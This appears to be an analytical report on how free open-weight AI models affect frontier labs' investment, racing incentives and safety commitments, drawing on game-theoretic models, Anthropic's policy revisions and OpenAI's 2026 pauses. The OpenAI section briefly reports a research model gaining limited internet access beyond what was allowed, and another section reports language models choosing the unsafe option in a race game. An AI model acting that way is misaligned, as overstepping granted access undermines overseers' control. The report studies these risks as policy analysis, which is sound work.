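Let f(x) be what a customer would pay per day for a model that cost x to train, if there were no alternative. If the best free model cost x and the lab's model cost y, the customer pays the lab f(y) − f(x). Now suppose the lab has n customers and could replace y with a better model, z, which it would sell for D days. After t days the free model will improve to x′, which is better than y but not as good as z. The upgrade adds

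n × t × (f(z) − f(y)) + n × (D − t) × (f(z) − f(x′))

to the lab's income. If the free model had stayed behind y, the upgrade would have added n × D × (f(z) − f(y)), which is more.

In a made-up example, a customer would pay $10 a day for the old model and $14 for the new one, which sells for 100 days. If the free model is never worth $10 a day to the customer, the upgrade adds $400 per customer. If the free model becomes worth $12 a day after 40 days, the upgrade adds 40 × $4 plus 60 × $2, or $280. A lab that must spend $300 per customer on training would train the new model only in the first case.

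A company with no model yet is easier to discourage than an established lab. It would earn f(z) − f(x) per customer per day, which falls with every improvement in the free model, even one that doesn't change the established lab's incentive to upgrade. All this assumes that only one company sells a closed model. If two sold equally good ones, competition between them would remove most of the profit even without a free model.

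Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the investment argument on X on 17 July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on things like chips and data centres. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball was referring to how fast the best models improve. Ball thought open models sped up the adoption of capable AI about as much as closed ones. Ball didn't mean the argument as praise, and warned in the same post that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

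In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert agreed with Ball about the economics but welcomed the result. Closed labs would have less profit to reinvest, and investors would put in less money because they expected lower profits. Lambert thought this would give society more time to deal with new capabilities, and didn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

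There is little sign yet that investors have been scared off. Nvidia's shares fell when K3 came out, but Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) argued that the model was good news for Nvidia, which sells the chips to run it. Some investment may therefore move from training models to running them. Just as Moonshot published K3's weights, the newsletter The Signal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre. Four months later Anthropic raised over $90 billion from the public. The labs might have raised even more without K3.

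Free models may make labs hurry more, at least in the short run, according to a June essay by Ball quoted in Willison (2026). Ball argued that labs depend on the few months after a release, before competition squeezes their margins, so "every week of delay" shortens the time they have to recover their costs. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and earns $25 million a week until a free model catches up. If that happens 16 weeks after the model is ready, the lab can spend four weeks on extra safety testing and still break even. If it happens after 12 weeks, any delay means a loss. When free models catch up sooner, a lab therefore has less reason to start its next model, but more reason to rush out one it has already finished.

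### A prize for arriving first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, leaves investment aside and models how fast labs would choose to go with the computers they have. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

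Going slower gives safety research more time, which usually makes the race less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff. If there isn't one, each lab gets B for finishing, and one lab also wins a prize, Π. A lab's payoff is

chance of no catastrophe × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where T is the month in which the lab finishes, r is a monthly discount rate and p is its chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by e^κ. Gan's κ is 0.075, so a lab that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, instead of a third.

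Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers taking a month longer. The lab counts the costs and benefits as follows.

- The danger falls, but only at this lab, which accounts for one Nth of the industry's total. If a month's delay by everyone would cut the total hazard by v, this lab's delay cuts it by v/N. (The total hazard is the risk added up over the whole race. A total of H means that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).)
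- The lab gets its payoff a month later, which costs it r.
- Its chance of winning the prize falls, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB).

The delay is worthwhile if v/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

v ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, it is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A lab won't slow down unless an extra month would cut the total hazard by at least 0.083. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, the hurdle would be just 0.25%, because the labs would all finish together and one of them would still get the prize.

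In Gan's baseline, racing labs put 50% of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and have a 6% chance. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend exactly half their computing on research. The baseline therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for labs to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they will.

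### Does a spoiler shrink the prize?

Gan also cut the prize share from 0.50 to 0.25 with everything else fixed. Labs then put 8.4% of their computing into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 48.7%. A spoiler might have a similar effect, since a lab has less to gain from winning if a free model will soon match whatever it builds. This is an inference made for this report, as Gan doesn't model spoilers.

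The inference holds only if the free model reduces the prize by more than it reduces B, which every lab gets whether or not it wins. The table below uses Gan's results for different prize shares, but the interpretation in the first column and the hurdles in the lower three rows are this report's own. The prize is initially worth three times B.

| What the free model reduces | Prize share | Racing hurdle | Computing spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
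|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, by two thirds | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| The prize and B, equally | 0.50 | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| B, by two thirds | 0.75 | 12% | 95% | 81.4% |

If B and the prize fall by the same proportion, the labs' choices don't change, because every option is worth proportionally less. If only B falls, losing becomes worse and the labs race as hard as the model allows.

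The last row looks uncomfortably realistic. A free model several months behind the frontier is a good substitute for what the second- and third-placed labs sell but a poor one for the winner's product, so it would cut B first. It would shrink the prize only if it quickly caught up with the winner.

The prize also matters less if the danger is smaller. The hurdle fell to 1.7% when Gan refitted the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance were below about 12%, labs would put more than half their computing into research even with no prize for speed, because they are impatient and each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a race at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous, but they make the 75% baseline look extreme.

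This model leaves out Ball's effect, because the labs' payoffs don't include sales to customers and their computing doubles every six months regardless of revenue. Gan's calculations can still be used to estimate the effect roughly. Cutting the share of computing used for research from 50% to 25% delays the finish from 18 months to 22. Halving a lab's total computing would cause the same delay, so even a fall in investment that large would slow the lab by only about four months, on Gan's assumption that doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing.

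### If everyone published everything

Proposition 3 in Gan's paper concerns an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then share one frontier, so none can get ahead, and moving faster no longer helps a lab win the prize. This removes the κ term from the hurdle.

It also lowers the hurdle from Nr to r. If one of three labs does a little more research, it brings the shared finishing date forward by a third as much as if all three had done so, and it adds a third as much to the shared hazard. The thirds cancel when the lab compares the two, so it weighs the full hazard against each month gained. Labs therefore slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

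Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. Labs publish late, which gives the publisher a head start. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed it up. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Spoiler releases fall even further short of removing the prize for arriving first. A model's weights don't reveal how to build the next model, and the leader usually stays closed even when followers publish.

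### Running to stay ahead

The argument that free models make labs race faster starts from the idea that a firm innovates for the difference between what it would earn with a better product and what it earns now. Competition reduces both, but when two firms are neck and neck, it mostly reduces what they earn now, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead. Economists call this escaping competition. If competition gets too fierce, a firm that pulls ahead doesn't stay ahead long enough to profit, so it stops trying. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) describes the overall pattern as an inverted U, in which innovation rises as competition increases and then falls.

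The escape effect is strongest for AI labs when customers want only the best model, as in the earlier example, and weakest when a lab's income grows steadily with the size of its lead.

A restrained lab can feel pressure to speed up even in that second kind of market. Suppose, as before, that it earns 1 for each unit of its lead and needs 3 to pay its bills. With a free model of quality 5, it can stop at 8. If the free model improves to 8, the lab has to speed up to reach 11, whereas a lab already going as fast as it could wouldn't change its plans. This argument is original to this report, and it suggests that free models put the most pressure on the labs that would rather go slowly.

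Founders' psychology may add to this. People who found successful companies tend to be unusually confident that they will win, so it could take years of disappointing profits to persuade them to train less, whereas they notice straight away when a rival is catching up.

Labs, including those that give their models away, also compete for prestige. According to Interconnects, Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed. But three days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and promised open weights. Alibaba didn't build the model in three days, so K3 can have affected only when and how the company announced it.

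There is little evidence that free models have pushed the closed labs to advance faster. The investor Tunguz describes open and closed models as keeping pace with each other for nearly a year after DeepSeek's R1, until GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 brought a sharp improvement in 2026. Closed labs trying to escape competition could produce such a jump, but Tunguz attributes it to better model designs and the first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the labs would surely have used anyway.

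### More contenders

In Gan's model, adding labs raises the hurdle because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard. With the prize fixed at three times B, the hurdle is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The share of computing that the labs put into research rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and 81%.

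This assumes that an extra lab doesn't add danger by itself if all labs keep the same pace. Gan also tried the opposite assumption, that each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard. The incentive to race then peaks at three labs and falls beyond that, so individual labs may slow down as more join. Total risk still rose with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

In this model, a spoiler that bankrupts one of three labs would therefore slow the other two considerably, while one that brings in a fourth lab would speed up the other three. The slowdown might not make the world safer, especially if the bankrupt lab was the careful one.

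Free models can make labs race faster or slower. They deter newcomers who need to profit from selling a model, as the algebra above shows. But they also make it much cheaper to become a contender, because a newcomer can start from a good model rather than from scratch. Lambert notes that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less money than the American industry, and thinks one reason is that catching up costs less than inventing the next big idea.

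So free models should favour contenders that don't need to make money from the models themselves. A government is the clearest case. If it thinks it is too far behind to compete, it might spend its money on defending itself against other countries' AI. If an open model then brings its researchers close to the frontier, competing looks possible again. Low margins won't deter a government that wants military or political power. Cloud companies and advertisers can also afford to join the race.

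### How people behave in a race

These models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested what people actually do. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the study analysed the choices of 338 of them in 172 pairs.

Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than the payments for individual rounds. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending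 on the group.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, though the researchers had predicted that people facing the 90% maximum would play safer. A separate gambling task, meant to measure how much risk people like to take, didn't predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe 64% of the time over the same rounds.

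The remaining results are more tentative because they come from a later search for other patterns. Players copied each other, and the odds of a player choosing unsafe were a little over twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant in a version of the analysis that leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose unsafe again. Unsafe play also puts players ahead, so the effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the effect of the habits that led to it.

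If labs copy each other in the same way, a spoiler that releases a poorly tested model could lower standards at other labs even without taking many customers. But every pair in the experiment faced the same competitive pressure, so the experiment can't show whether a closer rival or a new one makes people less careful. The players also risked only their own money, in small amounts.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, compared with 56% for people. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

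Adding players didn't steadily increase how often the models chose the unsafe option. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so this isn't a clean test of Gan's prediction. Position in the race had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading (33% against 20%), but it took more risks when leading if Pham and colleagues told it to play someone who liked risk.

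These results are weak evidence of how labs would behave. Telling a model to be bold instead of cautious raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any feature of the race did. It is also unclear whether the models could follow the game. In a test by Pham and colleagues, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

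### Which effect wins

The effect on the lead probably dominates at first, and it speeds labs up. A good free model can take customers within weeks, and a lab with money in the bank and computers already on order can respond by releasing its next model sooner. But Zhang and colleagues' rough estimates imply that open models on their own would exert only about a quarter of the pressure to speed up. Most of it comes from other closed labs, which would keep racing if every free model disappeared.

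The effect on investment takes longer. Anthropic has already committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing by 2030, so if investors lost enthusiasm today, it would mostly affect what Anthropic can build several years from now. Investment matters most when a lab has to raise more money, and when free models catch up so fast that a new model can't earn back its training cost. In those cases, free models would slow the labs that depend on model sales, as Ball predicts.

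The number of contenders matters most when the free model is good enough to build on and somebody is willing to pay without expecting a profit from the model. China may already meet both conditions. Lambert reports that President Xi Jinping publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source the week K3 came out. He thinks China's economic planners are happy to spread the technology now and profit from it later.

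A free model could therefore speed up the race for a year or two and slow it after that, unless the contenders it brings in make up for the labs that slow down. Even then, the slowdown might not help a restrained lab much, because that lab and others like it would be slowing for lack of money, while governments and companies with other income could carry on. And in Gan's model, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less than it does.

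## Can one lab keep its restraint by acting alone?

Anthropic made the best-known attempt by an AI lab to bind itself in advance, and it loosened that commitment nearly five months before Kimi K3 came out. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

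### From a promise to a condition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful labs would lose their ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its unconditional commitments are modest. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

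Anthropic's argument applies equally to a careless company that sells its models and one that gives them away. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen, so it wasn't blaming any particular release. Government mattered mainly because it seemed unlikely to regulate enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". The assessment also reports a reason for the rewrite that was unrelated to competitors. The old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

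Anthropic's promise had an escape clause from the start, so critics were only partly right to say that the company had turned an unconditional promise into a conditional one. In 2023 the clause covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to cross one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would be adding little risk, but it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

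The bigger change is to the default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This matters a great deal because most of the time nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic no longer needs evidence that a rival is dangerous before it can use weaker safeguards, and it can keep them until there is evidence that its rivals are safe.

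Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new public reports on risk, though Anthropic largely assesses itself. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

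Mowshowitz agreed that openly changing the policy was better than quietly breaking the promise, but thought Anthropic should still face consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. He also called the old policy "obviously unworkable", so even some of the harshest critics didn't want Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would.

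In the trust dilemma described earlier, each lab holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will. A lab that has rewritten one promise under competitive pressure will find it harder to convince its rivals that it will keep the next one.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the two conditional promises of delay that version 3.0 introduced. Both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up to about double its earlier rate, probably because AI is doing the research.

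The last row of this table is this report's inference from the cases that the appendix on competitors leaves out.

| Rivals that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Some, all with strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
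| Some, at least one without strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

A single spoiler could put Anthropic in the last row. If a company is about to publish the weights of a highly capable model, Anthropic no longer has a clear lead, so the first promise lapses. The second lapses too, because it is hard to argue that the risk is contained when anyone can remove the model's safeguards. This can happen even if the spoiler takes none of Anthropic's customers.

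Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In version 3.4 it goes a little further, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover. The statement may be sincere, but a rival can't rely on it.

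One procedural check applies if Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous. Its board and the trust that elects most of the board must both approve the risk report. The company must also publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements discourage casual use of the marginal-risk argument, but the argument gets easier to make with each new free model.

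Other labs had similar exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A spoiler release could trigger this clause. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

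These clauses are a poor guide to what labs do. Anthropic's most prominent act of restraint in 2026 was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, which it had never promised to do. It withheld the model six weeks after dropping its pause commitment, and its new policy has no threshold for hacking.

### OpenAI after Kimi K3

OpenAI also continued to show restraint after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a strong free model. A month later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's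 safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

OpenAI blamed both September delays on its own safety problems rather than on a rival's release or a government order. Any pressure from free models to hurry wasn't strong enough to prevent the delays. But they were short, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

We can use Zhang and colleagues' formula for how fast a developer loses market share to estimate the effect of an 11-day delay. At their rate of 2.07 a year, a lab would lose about 6% of its share. If open models were the only competition, the rate would be 0.53 and the loss under 2%. In a six-month delay, the lab would lose about 64% of its share, or 23% if it competed only with open models. This is our own rough calculation, and it uses data from a marketplace where customers switch unusually easily. Still, it suggests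 that a lab can stop for a couple of weeks without losing much of its share, and that closed rivals are the main reason it would lose too much by stopping for much longer.

OpenAI's problem was also commercial, because a model that won't stay within its instructions is a bad product. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was dangerous because it was so good at what a customer might ask it to do. The events of autumn 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a profitable capability for the public's sake.

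### What one slow lab achieves

Gan used the racing model described earlier to calculate the effect of one lab slowing down for the whole race. One of the three labs cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule. The other two cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under the common rule. The lab therefore achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction by acting alone.

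A milder slowdown does about as well in relative terms. If the lab cuts its research to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the chance of catastrophe is 68%. A common rule at 10% would lower that chance to 52%.

Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab reducing its own hazard. By this report's calculation, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61% if the other two labs stayed at 50%. The lab removes about 14 percentage points by slowing down and only about 4 more by getting its rivals to slow down. The 14-point figure depends on Gan's assumption that each lab accounts for a third of the hazard when all three go at the same speed.

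It may seem odd that the rivals slow down at all, since one of their competitors has just dropped out. The reason is that each now has more to lose. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth three times B, the amount every lab gets if there is no catastrophe. With three equal labs, each expects a third of the prize plus B, or 2B in total. When one lab all but gives up on the prize, the other two each expect half of it plus B, or 2.5B. A month's head start is worth slightly more to them than before, about 0.056B instead of 0.05B, but as a share of what a catastrophe would destroy it falls from 2.5% to 2.25%. Adding the 0.25% monthly discount rate and multiplying by three, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard, gives a racing hurdle of 7.5% instead of 8.25%. (These figures are worked out for this report and treat the slow lab's chance of winning as zero.)

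Under the same simplification, this small effect reverses if the prize is worth less than B, and the remaining labs speed up when one drops out. A free model that quickly matched the winner could shrink the prize that far. All the labs would then race less hard to begin with, but one lab's restraint would make the others go slightly faster.

The rivals in Gan's model all want the prize. A chip maker that gives AI models away to sell chips has no such prize at stake, so it has no reason to slow down when a lab does. The 27% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a race with a spoiler. We also can't use Gan's model to predict whether the slow lab survives, because its payoffs don't include sales to customers.

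### When customers pay for safety

A lab could afford more restraint if customers paid extra for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab that sells access to several competing companies. In one example, the companies are travel agencies whose customer-service chatbot may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it wants a safer model. It can collect its own data for safety training or pay the lab to do more.

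An agency's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency collects, and n is the amount the lab uses, including a small baseline. ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the lab's data carries over to the agency's business. β is how quickly extra data reduces accidents, b is the cost of the accidents that training can prevent, and a is everything else.

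The agency adds data until one more item costs as much as it saves. Its best choice is

k = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ), where kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the price of an item of data and A is how much profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises by 1. So the agency has a total level of safety in mind, kₘ, and tops up whatever the lab provides. With β = 1, accidents would have to become four times as expensive for it to want twice as much safety.

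The lab also invests in safety, even though accidents cost it nothing directly, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it has to negotiate the fee and keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose it keeps half, charges a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5. The formulas imply that, while the agencies are still adding safety work of their own, the lab does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies make up the difference, each paying separately for work the lab could have done once for everyone.

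Tsoy also considers the case where the agencies could use an open-weight model instead. This option lets them negotiate lower fees but doesn't change the lab's best level of safety investment. As in this report's payoff model, though, a good enough free model could drive the lab out of the market. Agencies that switched would generally end up with less safety, because nobody would do safety training for all of them.

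Customers pay for safety when accidents would hurt them. Tsoy's analysis covers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. A bank would pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it gains almost nothing if the lab refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. The market can therefore fund a decision like OpenAI's to shelve an unreliable model, but it won't do much to fund withholding Mythos Preview.

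### Commitments a spoiler can't cancel

Anthropic's conditional promises are reasonable if its rivals would also prefer joint restraint, because the promises reassure a cautious competitor that it won't be left behind. They fail against a spoiler because one careless rival cancels them for everyone.

A narrower promise might last longer. A lab could commit to withholding a particular capability until a free model passes a named test of it. If the test had been full success on the browser-attack tasks described earlier, Kimi K3 would not have ended the promise. The promise would lapse only once a free substitute existed, which is also when withholding stops protecting many people. This proposal, which is original to this report, doesn't give the lab any more money, and someone independent would have to run the test.

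Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would stop managers from quietly cutting safeguards in a price war, but it would also make it harder for the lab to keep withholding a dangerous capability. In the earlier payoff example, a lab that must always fund adequate safeguards has to release that capability or close once the free model's quality passes 5.5, instead of 7.

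### Other ways to pay for restraint

Slowing research frees computers to serve customers. In Gan's model, a lab that cuts research from 50% of its computing to almost nothing can raise the share it uses for customers from 45% to 95%. This could bring in a lot of money for a lab that is turning customers away for lack of capacity. The gain wouldn't last, because a developer loses most of its market share soon after it stops releasing new models.

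Good service and a reputation for reliability would slow that decline. Charging by subscription may also help. Tsoy finds that a lab invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges per token. A per-token fee raises the customer's cost on every sale, which weakens the customer against its competitors, so the customer loses more than the lab receives. Anthropic still earns most of its revenue from usage-based sales, so it has room to change. But large customers may resist subscriptions when they could switch to a cheaper model next month.

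The lab could also copy the spoiler and sell complements that work with anyone's model, such as programming tools, security audits or help installing models. In the payoff example, the lab can withhold until the free model's quality reaches 7. Earning an extra 1 from complements raises that limit to 8, and earning an extra 3 removes it because that covers all the lab's costs.

Selling computing or services around models is the most complete solution in theory, but the hardest to carry out. Amazon and Google already sell computing on a scale no lab can match, and Stability AI couldn't make enough money from services around its free models. A lab that succeeded would start to gain from cheap models, including dangerous ones, and so would share some of the spoiler's incentives.

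Finally, the lab could publish a safer free model before the spoiler publishes a dangerous one. In the earlier example, a spoiler paid 1 to publish a model of quality 8, which cut the lab's income from 5 to 2. The spoiler gained half of what the lab lost, for a net profit of 0.5.

Now suppose the lab first publishes its own free model of quality 6.5, without the dangerous capability. Its income falls to 3.5, which still covers its costs. The spoiler's model would now reduce that income by only 1.5. The spoiler would gain 0.75 from this reduction but end up 0.25 worse off overall, so it doesn't publish. The lab has given up 1.5 to avoid losing 3.

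The trick works only if the spoiler can't publish a model better than quality 8. If it could publish a model of quality 9 for the same cost, publishing would be worthwhile again. The lab would also have to keep publishing better free models as the spoiler improved, and each one would reduce its own sales. It would have to leave dangerous knowledge out of these models, because users could remove safeguards that only made them refuse. And a company that publishes models to recruit developers or please its government would keep publishing anyway. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest real example of a leading lab giving away a modest model, and it didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 a year later.

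### Why threats don't work

Companies that compete repeatedly can sometimes restrain each other by threatening to retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab gets 3 each year while both hold back, 4 in the year it releases alone, and 1 each year after the other retaliates by releasing too. Releasing first therefore gains it 1 that year and loses it 2 in every later year. If the lab values each year at least a third as much as the year before, the threat is enough to make it hold back.

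The threat of retaliation works because the rival also sells models and would earn less from them. Suppose the rival is instead a chip maker that gets 3 while both hold back and 4 once it gives a model away. The lab retaliates by cutting its prices or publishing a free model of its own. The chip maker has no model profits to lose, so it still gets 4, and possibly more, since cheaper AI increases demand for chips. Releasing is therefore better for it in every year, however much it cares about the future.

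As the earlier example showed, a lab can deter some spoilers by threatening to release the capability it is withholding. But carrying out the threat would mean abandoning the restraint that the threat was supposed to protect.

A better target would be the spoiler's own business. A lab that buys billions of dollars' worth of computing could threaten to switch suppliers if its current one gives away a competing model. Anthropic has already weakened that threat by signing long contracts. To keep this leverage, a lab would have to sign shorter contracts, which would probably cost more and make its supply of computing less certain.

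## Can labs agree to hold back when one firm gains from breaking ranks?

Two labs that both depend on selling AI models for their income may be able to hold back together without a contract, because a disaster would hurt them both. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when this is possible. Their model has only two firms and neither is a spoiler, so it covers the easy case.

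### Pacing and racing

Each firm in the model chooses how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is all the progress it has made so far. Safety research and society's defences also improve, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and this raises the safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle without danger. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time. The hazard (roughly, the chance per year) may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then each firm earns

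profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing firm, which goes at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing firm, which adjusts to its position. A pacing firm races when it is behind. When it is ahead, it may race for a while, but then it usually pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Two pacing firms that are level at the threshold both advance at speed g and run no risk. If they are level but above it, they pause unless the threshold is so far below them that waiting would be worse than the danger. Firms that would have slowed down together early on may therefore refuse to do so later.

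Suppose α is 0.25, β is 0.15 and g is 0.4, with time in years. Two firms that race advance 1 unit a year, and two that pace advance 0.4. Racing gives each firm an extra 0.6 units a year, and each unit that both firms gain raises profits by about α − β, or 10%. Profits therefore grow about 6 percentage points faster in a race. A hazard of 6% a year exactly cancels that gain. In general, pacing together is at least as good as racing together if

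effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing as much as the real hazard does. If future profits lose 20% of their value a year, pacing forever is worth 1/(0.20 − 0.04), or 6.25 times today's annual profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.20 − 0.10 + hazard), which is also 6.25 at a hazard of 0.06, but only 5 at a hazard of 0.10.

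There is a higher cutoff at (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | Both firms race, and they can't sustain pacing |
| 0.06 to 0.15 | Both firms pace, or both race |
| Above 0.15 | Both firms pace, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

If the hazard is below 0.06, either firm can guarantee itself more by racing, whatever the other does. The higher cutoff applies when a firm's rival will never slow down. A firm that is slightly ahead can avoid the danger for a while by slowing to the threshold's speed. But it gives up 0.6 units a year of its own progress and gets nothing back from its rival, so its profits grow 15 percentage points more slowly. Slowing down therefore makes sense only if the hazard is higher than 0.15.

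In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but each needs to expect the other to do so. This is another form of the trust dilemma described earlier. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can keep each other pacing in this range if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks ranks.

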